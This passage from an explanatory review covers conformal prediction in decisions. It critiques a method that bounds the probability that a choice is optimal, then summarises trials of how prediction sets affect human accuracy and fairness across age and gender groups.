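For a proposed decision z, the method first works out all the outcomes for which z would be optimal. For linear programs, this region has a simple description. The method then proceeds as follows:

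1. Use a generative model to draw a plausible outcome for the current context.
2. Find the largest ball around this outcome that fits inside the region where z is optimal.
3. Compare the ball's radius with the model's errors on n held-out cases. If k errors are smaller than the radius, give z a score of k/(n + 1). If the drawn outcome lies outside the region, the score is zero.
4. Repeat this for several draws and average the scores.

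Suppose a driver plans to take route A over route B, and there are 99 held-out trips. In four draws, A is faster by 9, 6 and 2 minutes and slower by 1 minute. If 95 of the held-out errors are below 9 minutes, 80 are below 6 and 30 are below 2, the four draws score 95%, 80%, 30% and 0%. These scores average about 51%, which the method gives as a lower bound on the probability that A is the better route.

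The estimate is meant to be cautious. In the draw where A is 6 minutes faster, the ball covers only outcomes up to 12 minutes in A's favour, so an outcome in which A is 15 minutes faster counts as a failure, even though A would be the right choice.

Zhou and colleagues state that the reported probability is a valid lower bound on average over contexts and calibration samples, so it can be too high for a particular patient or trip. Even the average claim seems to need more than exchangeable data, the theorem's only assumption. Suppose half of all days are rainy. The model predicts that route A will be 10 minutes faster on rainy days and half a minute faster on dry days, but A is actually slower by those same amounts. The errors are therefore 20 minutes on rainy days and 1 minute on dry days. On a rainy day, about half the held-out errors are below the predicted advantage of 10 minutes, so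 A gets a score of about 50%. On a dry day, none are below half a minute, so A gets zero. The average score is about 25%, yet A is never the better route. The calculation goes wrong because the model's errors are largest when it predicts the largest advantage.

A high probability of being optimal is also different from safety. For the patient in the third section who is either healthy or has COVID-19, the robust choice was to order more tests. But in hindsight tests are not the best action for either condition, so the method would give them a score of zero. Likewise, demand will almost never be exactly 108 MW, so a grid operator's choice to hold that amount would score close to zero. The score is most useful for choices between a few clear alternatives, and a planner should consider it together with the consequences of being wrong.

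### Do people decide better with prediction sets?

A doctor could also look at the uncertainty set and decide for herself, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined. Suppose the set contains "healthy" and "COVID-19", and the doctor knows that the patient's husband has just tested positive. If she had a probability for each condition, she could update it, but the set doesn't include probabilities.

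Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether prediction sets help people in a pre-registered randomized trial with 450 paid participants in its main part. The participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence refers to. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The top-three sets and the conformal sets had about the same coverage, but the size of the conformal sets varied with the model's uncertainty.

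Participants given conformal sets were more accurate than those given three fixed suggestions in all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed suggestions. Accuracy was highest when the set contained a single answer. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The conformal sets were also smaller on average (between 1.7 and 2.5 answers instead of three), so the trial doesn't fully show how much of the benefit came from a shorter list and how much from knowing how uncertain the model is. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues used a procedure that produced larger sets, with an average of 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained a single answer.

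In two of the three tasks, people with conformal sets did worse than the model did alone. In the emotion task, the model's top answer was correct 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points above the accuracy of participants who saw its sets. When the model was poor at recognizing a type of object, its sets tended to make people less accurate on that type than they were without help.

The trial provides evidence about real human decisions, which the simulations can't, but the stakes were small payments. The participants came from the general population, and the tasks needed no expertise. Every wrong answer counted the same, so the trial doesn't show whether sets help people avoid the most harmful mistakes, which is the purpose of a robust decision.

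### Equal coverage, unequal help

A second trial tested whether prediction sets help more with some groups of cases than with others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people for three new tasks: guessing occupations from photographs, guessing occupations from short biographies, and recognizing emotions in recorded speech. They grouped the cases by the age or gender of the person shown, described or recorded.

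The trial compared ordinary conformal sets with Mondrian sets, which have a separate threshold for each group and therefore equal coverage. It also included sets built to reach a chosen average size, without conformal calibration. For each group, the researchers estimated how much a set raised the odds of a correct answer, compared with no help. The table shows the ratio of the largest group estimate to the smallest, so 1 means equal help. The largest difference in average set size between groups is in brackets.

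| Task | Ordinary conformal sets | Equal coverage | Chosen average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations from photographs, by age | 1.26 (0.75) | 1.51 (3.16) | 1.11 (1.10) |
| Occupations from biographies, by gender | 1.12 (0.03) | 1.33 (0.43) | 1.34 (0.01) |
| Emotions from speech, by gender | 1.01 (0.07) | 1.28 (0.71) | 1.02 (0.12) |

Equalizing coverage widened the gap in all three tasks. To reach 90% coverage in a group that is harder for the model, the method has to add more answers to that group's sets, and people find larger sets less helpful. With equal coverage, the odds of a correct answer for photographs of older people were 9% lower than with no help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

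This complicates the case for group guarantees. In the reserve-power example, a separate threshold for stormy days produces a larger set, so the optimizer automatically holds more reserve in storms. But if a person has to choose one answer from the set, the same correction can make the choice harder.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead of equal coverage, but their results only partly support this. In the biography task, the sets with a chosen average size were almost equally large for men and women, yet they had the widest gap of the three methods. The gaps are also uncertain. A ratio of the largest to the smallest effect can't be below 1, so random variation alone pushes it up. Even if equalizing coverage had no real effect on the gap, the gap would appear wider in all three tasks about one time in eight by chance.

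More trials would help, but they are slow and expensive. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) uses a language model in place of human participants to study the fairness of more methods, and compares the model's results with those from people. This could help researchers choose which methods to test in human trials. They would still need a trial with doctors or grid operators to learn whether experts, who have their own knowledge and for whom some errors are worse than others, respond to the sets in the same way.
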